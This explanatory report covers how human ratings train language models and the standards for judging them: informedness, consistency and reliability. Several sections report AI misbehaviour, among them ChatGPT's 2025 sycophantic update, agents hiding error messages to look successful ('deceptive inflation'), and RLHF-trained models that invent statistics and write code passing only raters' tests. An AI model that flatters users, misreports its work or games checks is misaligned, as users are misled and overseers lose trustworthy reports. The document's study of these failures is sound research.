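# Quality criteria for human feedback that shapes AI behaviour

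## How human judgements reach a model, and three standards for them

Human feedback in artificial intelligence (AI) consists of people's judgements of a model's output, or of the rules it should follow. Developers use these judgements to train, test and correct the model. Most human feedback now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Such a model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. This teaches it grammar, facts and styles, but not which of many possible continuations a user would find helpful, honest or safe. Developers cannot write a formula for those qualities, so they ask people. A rater is anyone whose judgement they collect, whether an hourly contractor, an employee, or a user pressing a button under an answer.

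The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model on the raters' judgements to predict which outputs raters would prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whatever the raters missed or got wrong can pass through both steps into the language model. It therefore matters whether the raters knew enough (informedness), whether their judgements fit together (consistency), and whether other raters would have produced the same result (reliability).

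### From a comparison to a change in behaviour

Feedback usually comes from comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters are asked to compare because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side and asks which is better. A reader can usually pick one, even though no program can check which is better.

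Raters can often indicate how strongly they prefer one answer to another. One common scale has five points, from A much better, through a tie, to B much better. Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Anthropic, like other developers, then discarded most of this detail by reducing each rating to a binary signal before fitting the reward model, leaving only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be right, only better than the alternative. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that developers mostly gave raters no way to reject both answers, so a rater who sees two harmful replies has to "prefer" one of them.

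A single comparison carries very little information. Developers fit the reward model to a large number of them, usually with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

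With equal scores, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the chance is 1 / 1.37, or about 73%. With a two-point lead, it is about 88%.

The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model scores A one point above B and the rater chose A, the penalty is about 0.31 and the scores shift slightly. If the rater chose B, the penalty is about 1.31 and the adjustment to the scores is about 2.7 times as large. A careless choice therefore moves the scores more when it goes against a clear favourite than when the two responses have similar scores.

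The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the reward model as a proxy rather than an absolute measuring device. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model is useful because it gives developers a simple quantity to minimise, but that it does not capture every source of variation in people's preferences.

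The fitted scores do not show who disagrees with whom. If 73 of 100 choices favour A, its fitted lead is about one point, whether every rater leans mildly towards A or 73 raters are sure of A and 27 are sure of B. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many raters' comparisons produces one score that depends on how the developer sampled the comparisons and on the rule that combines them, so the score is not a neutral "human preference".

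Once the reward model exists, the developer no longer needs a rater for each answer. The language model writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the standard version, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) sets out, the algorithm maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

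where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text that raters judged. Further away, the reward model's scores have little behind them, and training can turn up text that scores well and is bad.

For a similar reason, developers want comparisons of answers from the model they are currently training, or a closely related one, so the judgements quickly become outdated. Lambert describes a typical purchase from a data vendor as weekly batches over about six weeks, with one of the smaller contracts costing roughly $500,000. The buyer can expect to discard more data from the early batches, when the two sides are still working out the instructions.

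### Ratings, rubrics, thumbs and written norms

Comparisons are the most common input to a reward model, but human judgement also reaches models in other ways. Raters can write example answers, which the language model learns to imitate. They can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 5. Developers often convert these scores back into comparisons, for example by pairing the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

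A rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an output, breaks the overall verdict into parts. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, interviewed a rater on the freelance platform Outlier who scores real, anonymised chats this way. When a user has asked for a cover letter to go with a job description, she checks that the letter draws on the experience the job calls for, makes grammatical sense and has the right tone. A developer can see from her separate answers why a letter scored badly, which a bare preference for another letter would not show.

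Feedback from users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer costs much less to collect. These users have no training or instructions, and nobody knows exactly what they meant by any one press. OpenAI has still used this feedback to teach its models how to apply its written principles, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its statement about a faulty ChatGPT update.

Written principles are themselves a form of human judgement. A norm is a general rule about how a model should behave, as opposed to a verdict on one output, and a developer's written set of norms is a behaviour specification. OpenAI has its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution. In early work by Anthropic that Kirk and colleagues describe, people wrote the constitution and an AI system then applied it during training. The AI judge reads a norm together with two answers and returns a verdict on which answer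 fits the norm better, and the verdict goes where a rater's comparison would have gone. The human contribution comes earlier in this arrangement and reaches further, since one sentence can decide a great many comparisons. (Developers and researchers also survey the public about which norms it would support.)

Developers combine these routes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. Developers also judge how much weight to give each signal, and their choice shapes the trained model's behaviour.

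### A current example: Project Lily

Companies publish little about how they collect ratings, so a leak from September 2026 is unusually useful. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report for the technology news site 404 Media, drew on instruction guides, internal chat channels and the rating system itself. OpenAI pays hundreds of outside raters on this project to read real conversations from ChatGPT. A rater picks a task from a dashboard and works through it in three stages:

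- reading the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what the same user has asked for before;
- summarising what the user seems to want;
- rating and critiquing a set of answers that ChatGPT generated.

Two raters may score an answer differently because they value different things or because they read the request differently. Unlike an ordinary comparison, the written summary from the middle stage lets a reviewer tell these cases apart.

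One of the guides asks for answers that grasp the user's intent, help accurately, and have a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Two of the aims are to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, or less prone to flattery and easy agreement, and to stop it presenting itself as a person. Tech Times UK's summary of the leak, *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), lists some more detailed criteria. Raters look for emojis, condescension and "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not claim to know what an experience is like. Raters flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise check accuracy, which suggests that other teams do. One rater, paid more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and complained that the instructions keep changing and often conflict.

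That complaint comes from one person, and the leak does not show how much weight OpenAI gives these ratings in training. It does show that large-scale human rating continues. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's projects involve more than ten thousand contractors. One problem with the arrangement is that some contractors used AI to do the work and were fired for it. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

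### Why developers still ask people

Much of today's training runs without a human rater at each step. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. A program can also check some style requests, such as a request that every sentence of a poem start with the letter g. For much of the rest, an AI judge is faster and cheaper than a person. Lambert notes that nobody outside the AI companies knows the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models.

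AI judgement can also be very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI-written reviews of academic papers with reviews by well-paid human experts, which journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews scored higher on every measure the two researchers could construct. Human judgement was still needed to test the reviews. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, former journal editors and an AI judge both preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases. If only the AI judge had preferred them, a sceptic could have attributed the result to a taste that AI systems share.

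The same holds in training. Checking whether an AI judge applies a norm as its writers meant it requires human verdicts to compare with the judge's. Somebody also has to choose the norm, and there is no answer key for how warm a chatbot should be or when it should decline a request. Ratings matter most in these cases, where bad ones are also hardest to spot.

### Informedness, consistency, reliability and validity

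*Informedness* is the degree to which raters have and understand the facts that would change their judgement. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a rater must choose between a firm yes and a hesitant answer that recommends asking a pharmacist. A rater who does not know that the drugs interact dangerously may well choose the firm yes, but would switch on learning of the interaction. To meet the standard, the rater needs to know about the interaction, but not everything about pharmacology. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may reward confidence when the answer is wrong.

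*Consistency* is the degree to which the judgements of one rater, or one group, fit together across repeats, wordings and related cases. A rater who prefers the first goldfish poem on Monday and the second on Friday, with no new reason, is inconsistent. A rater who prefers poem A to B, B to C, and C to A is also inconsistent. No set of three scores can reproduce all three of these preferences, and a Bradley–Terry model's best fit is to score the poems equally, as if the rater had expressed no preference.

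Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, calls the stability of a person's answers over time "test–retest reliability". This report counts that stability as part of consistency, and uses "reliability" for how much the results change when the whole exercise is repeated with different raters, with a different panel or on another occasion.

*Reliability* is the degree to which the same procedure would give the same result with other raters, another panel or another occasion. For example, two members of Kirk and colleagues' team separately decided which of 70 articles belonged in their review. They agreed on 82%, then discussed and refined their criteria. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. When a group writes norms together, reliability depends on whether a second group, chosen and briefed in the same way, would arrive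 at similar norms.

*Validity* is whether a judgement measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable judgement can still be invalid. If every rater lacks the same fact about the two medicines, for example, they may all choose the dangerous answer, and their judgements will be perfectly reliable because they all agree.

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Among several other changes, OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but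 OpenAI went ahead because tests on a small number of users had looked good. It began withdrawing the update within days. The ratings were a fair measure of whether users liked an answer, but OpenAI had treated them as evidence that the answer was good for users, a mistake that collecting more ratings would not have fixed.

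## Deciding what a rating is meant to measure

Developers must decide what a rating is meant to measure before they can check how good it is. The rater may be reporting a fact, applying a written rule, or expressing a taste or a value. The rating form can look identical in all four cases, but a disagreement between two raters means something different in each.

### One disputed answer, read four ways

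A user asks a chatbot, "What are some acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet?" One answer says physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other lists some ways to do it. The pair comes from MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example of raters disagreeing over safety. Suppose one rater prefers the refusal and another prefers the list.

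The developer may want to know which answer is more accurate, for instance on whether hitting a dog makes it obedient or fearful. In that case, at most one of the two raters is right, and the developer can check by consulting research or a specialist in animal behaviour.

If the developer has a written rule, such as that the model must not explain how to hurt animals, raters should apply that rule rather than their own views. If they disagree about a response that recommends tugging on a dog's lead, either one of them misread the rule or the rule doesn't make clear whether a tug counts as hurting. The developer can then retrain the rater or rewrite the rule.

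If the rating expresses a taste, one rater may find the refusal preachy while the other finds the list long-winded, and neither is mistaken. The developer can choose a house style or let users set their own.

Disagreements about values are harder to resolve. Two raters may both know the research and like the same style, but one thinks an assistant should refuse to help because an animal suffers, and the other thinks owners are entitled to the information. Unlike people with different tastes, each thinks the other is wrong. No specialist can settle the question, though, and a developer who writes a rule to settle it has taken a side.

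In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that people who collect ratings tend to skip deciding what the ratings should measure and go straight to checking whether raters agree. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. One researcher's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. It switched from rating single sentences to rating longer exchanges because it expected raters to agree more. This made the ratings more reliable but somewhat less valid, because a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour that came up three times in an exchange now counted once, although repetition affects how strongly a claim influences listeners.

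### One guideline or many opinions

Developers can ask raters either to apply one shared guideline or to give their own opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach prescriptive annotation and the second descriptive annotation. (NLP stands for natural language processing.) A social media company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ratings, for which raters set their own opinions aside. Descriptive ratings work like a very detailed survey, so they suit a researcher who wants to know what different people find hateful.

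To show how much the choice matters, Röttger and colleagues split 60 raters at random into three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the prescriptive question but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

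| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The control group's result matters most for AI developers, who often give raters little more than a short definition. Its members agreed with each other no more than people giving personal opinions did, and they disagreed over much the same posts, so they had probably fallen back on personal opinion too. The posts were unusually hard to rate, because Röttger and colleagues picked ones that had split three earlier raters two to one. The experiment shows that people could follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines were right about hate speech.

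Descriptive ratings are expensive because a fair picture of opinion takes dozens or hundreds of raters from the relevant population for every item. One toxicity study that Röttger and colleagues cite used 641 raters for 15 texts. The developer also cannot easily tell an unusual opinion from a careless rating, because there is no correct answer to compare it with. Since standard training methods need one label per item, the developer may end up averaging away the differences of opinion it collected.

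The difficulties of prescriptive ratings come earlier. Somebody who knows both the subject and the data has to write the guidelines, and raters need time to learn them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators ran to 300 pages in a version that leaked in 2021. Raters still have to fill gaps with their own judgement. Somebody also has to choose the one belief that all raters will apply, and may ignore the people whom the rule affects most. But because the belief is written down, outsiders can read it and object to it.

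Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, but that choosing neither is a mistake. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how OpenAI and Anthropic handled words such as "helpful" in 2022, early in the history of RLHF. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases and tended to turn down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters "interpret these concepts as they see fit" and did not select them for agreement. As a result, "helpful" in OpenAI's data meant roughly what its researchers found helpful, while in Anthropic's it meant a blend of what many contractors found helpful.

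Neither company kept strictly to its approach. In one instruction, OpenAI told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to judge by company policy, public opinion or their own view. Anthropic ran a chat channel for hard cases, where raters could pick up its researchers' opinions. Coyne suspects that vague instructions partly explain why raters in this field so often disagree, and the results from Röttger and colleagues' control group give some support to this.

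Coyne also argues that whether a developer may overrule its raters depends on their role. If they are extending the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time for, it can overrule them freely. If they are supplying evidence about a fact or about what the public thinks, the developer has to take their verdict into account even when it disagrees. If they have authority, as a small legislature does, their decision stands. Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions. A developer that removes raters for disagreeing with it can no longer claim that its raters have authority.

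Small changes in a question's wording can change the role that raters take on. "Which best fits company policy?" encourages them to judge on the developer's behalf. When they answer "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", they give evidence about the public's views. With "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?", they decide for themselves what the system should be allowed to produce.

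### What written principles leave open

A developer who settles on written principles still relies on raters' judgement, because the principles can conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the latitude that remains "alignment discretion", by analogy with the discretion of judges, and propose a way to measure it. For each principle separately, they ask which of two answers fits it better. Every pair of answers then falls into one of three classes:

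- consensus, when one answer fits at least one principle better and the other answer fits none better;
- conflict, when each answer fits some principle better;
- indifference, when no principle separates the answers.

In one illustration, the two answers to a user's question are to take an aspirin and to see a doctor. The aspirin answer better fits the principle "be helpful" and the doctor answer better fits "refer to experts", so the rater has to decide which principle matters more.

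Buyl and colleagues applied this to two public datasets of human comparisons, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair fitted each principle better. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

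When principles conflicted, they counted how often raters sided with each one. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" pointed to different answers in 100 pairs and raters chose the less harmful answer in 80, "avoid harm" would have a supremacy of 0.8 over "be helpful". They then used these scores to fit one weight per principle, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of answers. No principle prevailed in every conflict, but the raters of HH-RLHF gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave little to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one would expect in a dataset about harmlessness.

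When there is a consensus, the rater should have nothing to decide. Buyl and colleagues call choices against the consensus arbitrary. In HH-RLHF, raters made such choices in 28.9% of the cases where there was a consensus. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in 14.4% of these cases when giving a general preference, 20.0% when judging helpfulness and 14.0% when judging safety.

That word is too strong for what they measured. Neither dataset comes with a full list of the principles behind it, and nobody had asked the raters to follow these 21. One principle is enough for a consensus if the other 20 are neutral, and a rater may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have interpreted the principles differently from the raters. Its own choices between the answers went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but GPT-4o had also supplied that consensus. Buyl and colleagues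 acknowledge that judging even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion. The 28.9% therefore mixes careless choices, unlisted reasons and different interpretations, in unknown proportions.

They also checked whether trained models ranked the principles as the raters had. A reward model built on Meta's small Llama 3 model and trained on HH-RLHF mostly did, putting 14% of pairs of principles in the opposite order. A Llama 3 language model that had been through RLHF reversed 71% of pairs, about the same as before the training (69%), so in this experiment RLHF did not bring the language model's priorities closer to the raters'.

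Revising the list of principles involves a trade-off. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs that none of them separates but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) offers a philosophical explanation of the difficulty that draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A clear principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle's terms, and how much weight to give it against other principles. For example, "avoid harm" does not settle whether a tug on a dog's lead is a harm. A rater, the author of the instructions or the person who chose the tie-breaking rule has to decide, and the final label does not show who did. Razeghi would like developers and raters to record their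 reasons, as judges do in their opinions, so that others can review them.

This argument shows that some interpretation always remains, but not how much. With detailed guidelines, Röttger and colleagues' raters disagreed only about 6% of the time on deliberately divisive posts. So for a narrow question, a developer can do most of the interpreting in advance and write it down. Doing the same for "be helpful" would be much harder, because it applies to almost anything a user might ask.

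### Why raters disagree

Developers commonly treat disagreement as noise and keep the majority's choice. This makes sense if the minority's choices are mostly mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption on the MultiPref dataset, in which four raters judged each pair of answers, and on Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs and three to five raters for each. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

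They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
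| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described what a server for PostgreSQL, a database program, does, and the other acted as the server and waited for a command. Each answer fits a reasonable reading of the request. Another user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between an answer of 356 words and one of 53.

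The percentages are uncertain because the three researchers who independently sorted pairs agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). But length alone came up far more often than errors in both datasets. Even where an answer contained an error, the raters were not necessarily careless, because some errors are hard to spot and raters may disagree about how serious an error is.

Ordinary reward models did not reflect these splits. If three of four raters prefer one answer, a majority label records that answer as the winner and omits the dissent. On HelpSteer2, one model trained on such combined labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed, and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions. Models trained on each rater's label separately also did not distinguish divisive pairs from agreed ones, even though an even split should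 pull the two scores together. A language model trained on such scores gets about as much reward for taking one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

AI judges also picked winners when human raters disagreed. The one that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner in 73.1% of pairs on which raters agreed, and in 76.0% of pairs on which they strongly disagreed. When raters were divided over whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that consistently followed its developer's policy of refusing whenever some people see a danger would therefore score badly.

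As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On MultiPref, their version picked the preferred answer as often as an ordinary reward model, about 66% of the time. It was better at detecting disagreement, though still weak. Given one pair of answers that raters disagreed on and one that they agreed on, it distinguished them about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

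A developer who has found a divisive pair needs to know the cause, since different causes call for different repairs. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of trouble:

- error: the rater did not follow the instructions;
- ambiguity: the instructions do not say enough;
- impossibility: the item does not contain enough information;
- subjectivity: the answer depends on the rater's own values or beliefs;
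- identity: the wrong kind of rater answered, as when an AI system fills in a survey of human preferences.

Retraining raters may correct their errors, but it won't fix an ambiguous instruction. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of raters, even though a flawed task was the more likely cause.

### Keeping disagreement or settling it

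Researchers differ over what to do with the disagreement among raters that remains after a developer has dealt with mistakes and unclear instructions, and some want to preserve it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes mental-health experts whose ratings diverged because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. If half of a panel scores an answer 1 out of 5 and the other half scores it 5, the average is 3, which reflects nobody's opinion. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that the method of combining ratings determines which interpretations a model can learn. Even a method designed for diversity can lose interpretations if it ends by selecting one acceptable answer and dropping the rest.

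However, a model has to give some answer, and a developer may want everyone who asks about disciplining a pet to get the same one. Differences in ratings also don't always reflect differences in values. As *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns, some raters have no real preference about the question, and there is little reason to preserve their answers as a viewpoint.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that raters should report their own preferences. They argue that most ratings already reflect a narrower judgement of how good an output is as the work of an assistant. A vegetarian can judge which of two steak recipes is clearer without wanting to eat either. On this view, developers should align each system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people it affects, and treat ratings as information about whether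 an output meets those standards. They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant would admit when it is unsure what the user wants and leave hard personal choices to the user, and that it might refuse to help harm other people.

If most users say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, the result is a fair measure of enjoyment but a poor measure of whether the model should write them, because it leaves out the claims of the copyright holders. Similarly, a majority vote on harmfulness will miss any kind of discrimination that most raters do not notice, and the people it targets may be better judges.

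Role-specific criteria work well for qualities such as clarity, which people with different tastes can still recognise. When the criteria concern values, people disagree about the criteria themselves before any rating begins. For example, people who disagree about disciplining pets will probably also disagree about what a good assistant should do when an owner asks about it.

Raters' reasons would at least show what kind of dispute it is. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) had 30 online raters score the fairness of a job advertisement and an advertisement for beauty products. The raters then marked the passages that mattered to them and explained how their background had shaped their reading. One rater first called the job advertisement "very fair", then noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude perfectly fluent bilingual people. A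 developer who saw only her first score might have mistaken this oversight for a difference in values. Other raters pointed out what they could not judge from experience, such as the needs of disabled people.

The reflection task took 32 minutes on average for two short texts. In follow-up interviews with five of the raters, some described painful memories or guilt about their own advantages. Other raters wrote almost nothing, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as withdrawing from personal questions. The researchers had filled both texts with cues about fairness and had no comparison group that skipped the reflection, so the study does not show how often reflection would change ordinary ratings, or whether it would improve them.

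Preserving disagreement also requires data that developers seldom publish. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets have several raters for each item and keep each rater's label. HelpSteer2, for example, originally came with only combined scores. Keeping the separate labels makes sense even for a developer who wants a single standard, because the developer can average them later but can't recover them from an average.

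Coyne recommends that developers split a rating into parts and decide the raters' role separately for each. For the question about pets, specialists in animal behaviour could judge the claims about training, and trained raters could check the answer against the developer's rule on cruelty. Users could say which tone they prefer, and a representative group could decide what the rule on cruelty should be. The developer would still have to decide how much each part counts towards the final score, which is itself a value judgement.

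## Giving raters the knowledge their judgement needs

A judgement is informed if it would stay the same after the rater learned the relevant facts. The rater who chose the firm yes about the two medicines would choose differently after learning them, but a rater who picks the clearer of two sound recipes would not, even if she knows little about cooking.

A developer can use a sample to test whether missing knowledge affected raters' verdicts. It collects verdicts, shows the raters facts they may have lacked, and asks again. Some people change their verdict even without new information, so a second group should rate twice without seeing the facts. If 30% of verdicts change in the first group and 10% in the second, the facts probably account for about 20 percentage points of the change. The test covers only the facts the developer thought to show.

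### Full information and its critics

Philosophers have used a similar test to explain what makes something good for a person. Wanting it isn't enough, because she may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Full-information accounts therefore define her good by what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Richard Brandt (1979) asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed and rational version of you would want you, as you are now, to want. The difference matters because that version of you wouldn't need a map, but would still want you to carry one.

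Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati objected that nobody could occupy this standpoint. To compare possible lives fairly, you would have to know what it is like to live each one. But someone who has experienced many ways of life cannot know what it is like to live in a closed religious community and never have known anything else. Rosati added that taking in so much might change your personality, and it is unclear why the preferences of such a different person should determine what is good for you. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim, despite serious conceptual and practical difficulties.

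The objection has little force against most rating tasks. A rater comparing two answers about medicines needs a few facts about drugs, not acquaintance with every possible life. It matters more when raters judge norms. Whether a chatbot should act as a companion to lonely people may depend partly on what long loneliness is like, and a page of facts cannot supply that. (Briefing a group that discusses norms raises further problems, such as who selects the facts.)

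### What a rater may lack

| What is missing | Example | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | The rater doesn't know that two drugs interact | Expert raters |
| Time | The rater has three minutes to check a claim about a long story | Fewer tasks per hour |
| Sources | The rater judges a historical date from memory | Search tools, original documents |
| Sight of what an agent did | An AI agent reports success and hides the error messages | A full log of its actions |
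| Later consequences | A user likes some advice but has not yet acted on it | Feedback after the outcome |

*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024) is an interview with a researcher who studies what happens when raters see only part of the work of an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as running programs. One danger is "deceptive inflation", in which training rewards the agent for making its work look better than it was, for instance by hiding error messages. Another is "overjustification", in which the agent spends effort proving that it did well when the user would rather it got on with the task. Full logs help with the first problem, but raters run short of time when a log is thousands of lines long.

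### Confident answers and factual errors

Raters who can't check the facts have to judge by something easier, such as tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of online workers mark 900 language model outputs for ten kinds of error, such as refusals, repetition and false claims. Another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A developer who collects only an overall score therefore learns little about accuracy.

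In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The online workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The workers even thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, when the researchers found fewer. (Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.) The researchers also found a correlation of 0.68 between confidence and high scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. The experiment is better evidence than that correlation because they varied the tone deliberately, although they acknowledge that they were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis.

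The workers were paying attention, since they gave lower ratings more than 97% of the time when Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers to a different question. But they also marked these answers as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the facts.

Replacing people with AI judges does not remove such biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how people and automated judges chose between two answers when one had been made more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon. AI judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, and people about half the time. Four reward models trained on public preference data also favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did.

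### Models that train against uninformed judges

A rater's blind spot does more damage when a model trains on the ratings, because the model can learn to exploit it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged two small models before and after RLHF. One model answered two-choice questions about long stories and argued for its answers. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could read the story but had only three minutes. The other model wrote programs. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

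Wen and colleagues used 250 questions for each task and did not tell raters which version of the model had produced each output. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong output.

| Task | Reward during training | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Reward model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Reward model fitted to users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
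| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. On the stories, the trained model invented statistics, picked out misleading passages and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that raters tried. In one case its program passed every test the raters wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set and often failed the raters' first test.

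A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. They inspected the code and found that the training software had cut off the stories after a few hundred words. In about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was too short to determine the right answer. The reward models did not receive the story at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check whether it was true.

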